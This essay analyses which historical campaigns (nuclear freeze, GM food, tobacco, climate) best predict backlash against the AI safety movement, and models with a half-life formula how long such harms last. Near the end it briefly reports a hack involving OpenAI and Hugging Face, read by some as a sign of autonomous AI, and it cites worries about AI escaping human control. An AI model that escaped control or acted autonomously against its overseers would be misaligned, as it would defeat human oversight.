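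Harrison found several technologies that protesters had helped to restrict. In the 1980s, the Nuclear Freeze campaign gathered millions of signatures for a halt to new nuclear weapons. Harrison estimates that it raised the chance of Ronald Reagan's turn towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, even though the weapons had enormous strategic value. Europe's campaign against GM food succeeded against a rich industry, even though the product had not caused a disaster. Campaigners attacked companies as unjust instead of arguing about probabilities, and Harrison thinks AI protesters should do the same.

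Harrison had taken part in AI protests. He also chose cases in which protest seemed to have had some influence, so they are no guide to how often protest fails. In 2023 he thought AI companies were probably lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had, which spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. That comparison became less convincing two years later, when a single network of pro-AI political committees started with more than $100 million.

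The GM case also differs from AI in ways that could cancel the effect. Shoppers had little reason to miss GM food, but many people already find AI useful. Harrison accepts that protesters have more influence while a technology is young, especially if universities are developing it. For example, Harvard researchers put on hold a test for a sunlight-reflecting experiment about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an Indigenous organization, objected. By that reasoning, the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s.

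Reason magazine cites the same technologies as a warning, arguing that AI could follow the path of nuclear power if a few bad events and public fear turn people against it. Only 17 percent of Americans told Pew that they expected AI to have a positive effect over the next two decades. Some of AI's benefits depend on public trust. For example, a tutoring system needs data about students, and a diagnostic system needs doctors and patients who will use it. People might give up these benefits out of anger about job losses or fear of a different kind of AI.

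Harrison and *Reason* agree that public opposition can hold back a technology. They disagree about whether holding back AI would be good, which depends on how dangerous AI is. GM food's safety record cannot settle that, because it is not evidence of AI's safety. But the warning has some merit for the movement's own future, because if AI turned out to be much safer than campaigners had said, people might blame them for lost medical treatments, as critics blame Greenpeace for delaying Golden Rice.

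### Recovery after a failed bill

Tobacco is the most hopeful precedent for AI safety campaigners, because tobacco campaigners lost a major bill in Congress in 1998 and still won much of what they wanted in 2009, with votes from both parties. Slow Boring's *The forgotten politics of "big tobacco"* attributes much of the progress in between to state and local campaigns. Federal action stalled after George W. Bush became president, and campaigners concentrated on restricting where people could smoke. New York City's 2002 ban on smoking in nearly all bars and restaurants seemed radical, but it brought little electoral backlash, and most states followed.

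Smoking bans were popular because most people did not smoke and disliked the smell, so they benefited immediately, whatever they thought about government regulation. Michael Bloomberg, the mayor behind New York's ban, had less success when he tried to restrict large sugary drinks, which do not harm people at the next table.

AI also affects people who don't choose to use it. Workers may lose their jobs to it, and families may live beside a noisy data centre. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, which the climate campaigner's essay cites, 64 percent of people worried about job losses and 27 percent about AI escaping human control. Campaigners could start with the more common worries, but that would weaken the comparison with tobacco, because a ban on smoking in bars directly reduced the harm campaigners cared about most, while a law on job losses or data centres might do nothing to prevent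 a catastrophe.

The tobacco campaign also had advantages that AI safety may lack. The Bush administration threatened to veto FDA regulation in 2008, so the law passed a year later needed a new president as well as Republican votes. States were free to regulate tobacco before Congress did, whereas the Trump administration has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Cigarettes also weren't a necessity. Slow Boring argues that tobacco is a poor model for climate policy because people still need fossil fuels for uses such as freight and farming. As more people come to depend on AI for their work, the same objection will apply to AI safety.

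### No close precedent

*Analysis of key AI analogies* argues that no precedent closely matches AI across more than 50 characteristics that matter for governing it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review that also covers comparisons with nuclear weapons, reports that researchers repeatedly cite the same differences: AI is software, it is advancing unusually fast, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Historians also have only one nuclear age to study, so they cannot tell which of its features were accidents.

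The choice of comparison can affect policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* reviews how metaphors influence the study and regulation of AI. Campaigners who keep hearing that AI safety is the next climate change may avoid a bill they could have passed, while those who prefer the tobacco comparison may take too little care to avoid losing.

To be useful, a precedent only needs to share the features that made a particular harm last. We can learn from ASSIST that officials who fear complaints may censor themselves, without settling whether AI is more like nuclear power or tobacco. Someone who rejects every precedent also has no historical grounds for expecting a backlash to fade quickly.

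### A different precedent for each harm

On partisan identity, AI safety is closer to climate in the early 1990s, when many Republicans had not yet taken a side, than to the cap-and-trade fight. Tobacco shows that such a situation need not end in a lasting partisan divide. If an AI bill fails, the number of Republicans who openly support AI rules afterward would be a better sign of whether AI safety is following climate or tobacco than the vote on the bill.

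The complaints against ASSIST are a better guide to lost access than climate is, because they made health officials cautious without a party divide. Party pressure explains much of the access that climate campaigners lost. OpenAI's subpoenas could affect its critics much as the complaints affected health officials.

The risk that donors will withdraw has only a partial precedent. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids depended on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation much as many AI safety groups depend on Good Ventures. But that foundation did not depend on cigarette companies doing well, whereas some AI safety donors could lose money if a campaign succeeds, in addition to risking their reputations if it fails.

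None of the cases fits AI safety well yet on vocabulary. Opponents of cap-and-trade attacked the name of a specific policy, and AI safety has no single policy that most voters know by name. If "doomer" sticks, the label will resemble the stigma on GM food in one respect, because a new name will not help much while opponents can keep using the old one.

Nuclear power and GM food are the best precedents for lasting distrust of AI companies, but they are not a basis for predicting how long a backlash against the AI safety movement would last.

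### A short window for AI policy

The length of a harm matters less if governments will make the most important decisions about AI within a few years. Suppose a harm starts at full strength and has a half-life of *h* years. After *t* years, 2^(−*t*/*h*) of it remains. Over a window of *T* years, the average harm as a share of a permanent one is

(*h* / (*T* ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)).

| Half-life | Average harm over 30 years | Average harm over 4 years |
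|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 34% |
| 5 years | 24% | 77% |
| 20 years | 62% | 93% |

Over 30 years, a harm with a 20-year half-life does more than two and a half times as much damage as one with a 5-year half-life, but over four years it does only about a fifth more. A movement with 30 years to work can therefore worry mainly about partisan identity, while one with four years would also have to worry about an offended senator or a nervous donor, because either might not come back in time. *What AI governance can learn from climate* adds that trust and contacts in parliaments take a long time to build, and that AI campaigners have less time than climate campaigners had.

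The calculation assumes that the fight happens just as the window opens. If it happens five years earlier, a harm with a 5-year half-life will have halved by the time the window opens, and will average 38 percent of its full strength over the four years. The argument also assumes that the important decisions are concentrated in those four years, because such a harm does the equivalent of only about three years of full-strength damage over four years, compared with about seven over 30 years. Second Thoughts predicts that the work of managing AI risks will go on indefinitely. If so, the 30-year window is more realistic.

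Fast change in AI could also make the harm from a backlash fade sooner. Rules go out of date quickly, so legislators may forget a quarrel over a bill that no longer makes sense. A frightening incident could give a politician who had opposed AI rules an excuse to support them. Support for new American reactors regained much of what it had lost within months of Three Mile Island. If visible AI incidents cut the half-life of the harm from five years to one, its average over a four-year window would fall from 77 to 34 percent of its initial level.

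The half-life would have to shrink a lot to cancel the effect of a short window. The formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *T*, so a 5-year half-life in a 30-year window is equivalent to an 8-month half-life in a 4-year one. Opinions may change that fast after an incident, but some of the ways movements recover cannot speed up. Congressional elections come every two years however quickly AI improves, and a hostile senator may have six years left in office.

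Incidents may not help much either. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that neither Hurricane Sandy nor the Pakistani floods of 2022 led to change in proportion to the problem. It describes the same pattern after a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many people took the hack as a warning about autonomous AI, others answered that it was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and news coverage turned to other subjects. Incidents are least likely to shorten a partisan divide, because committed partisans tend to interpret new events in line with their party. They might do more to restore lost access, since an official who avoided campaigners before an incident may need their advice after it.
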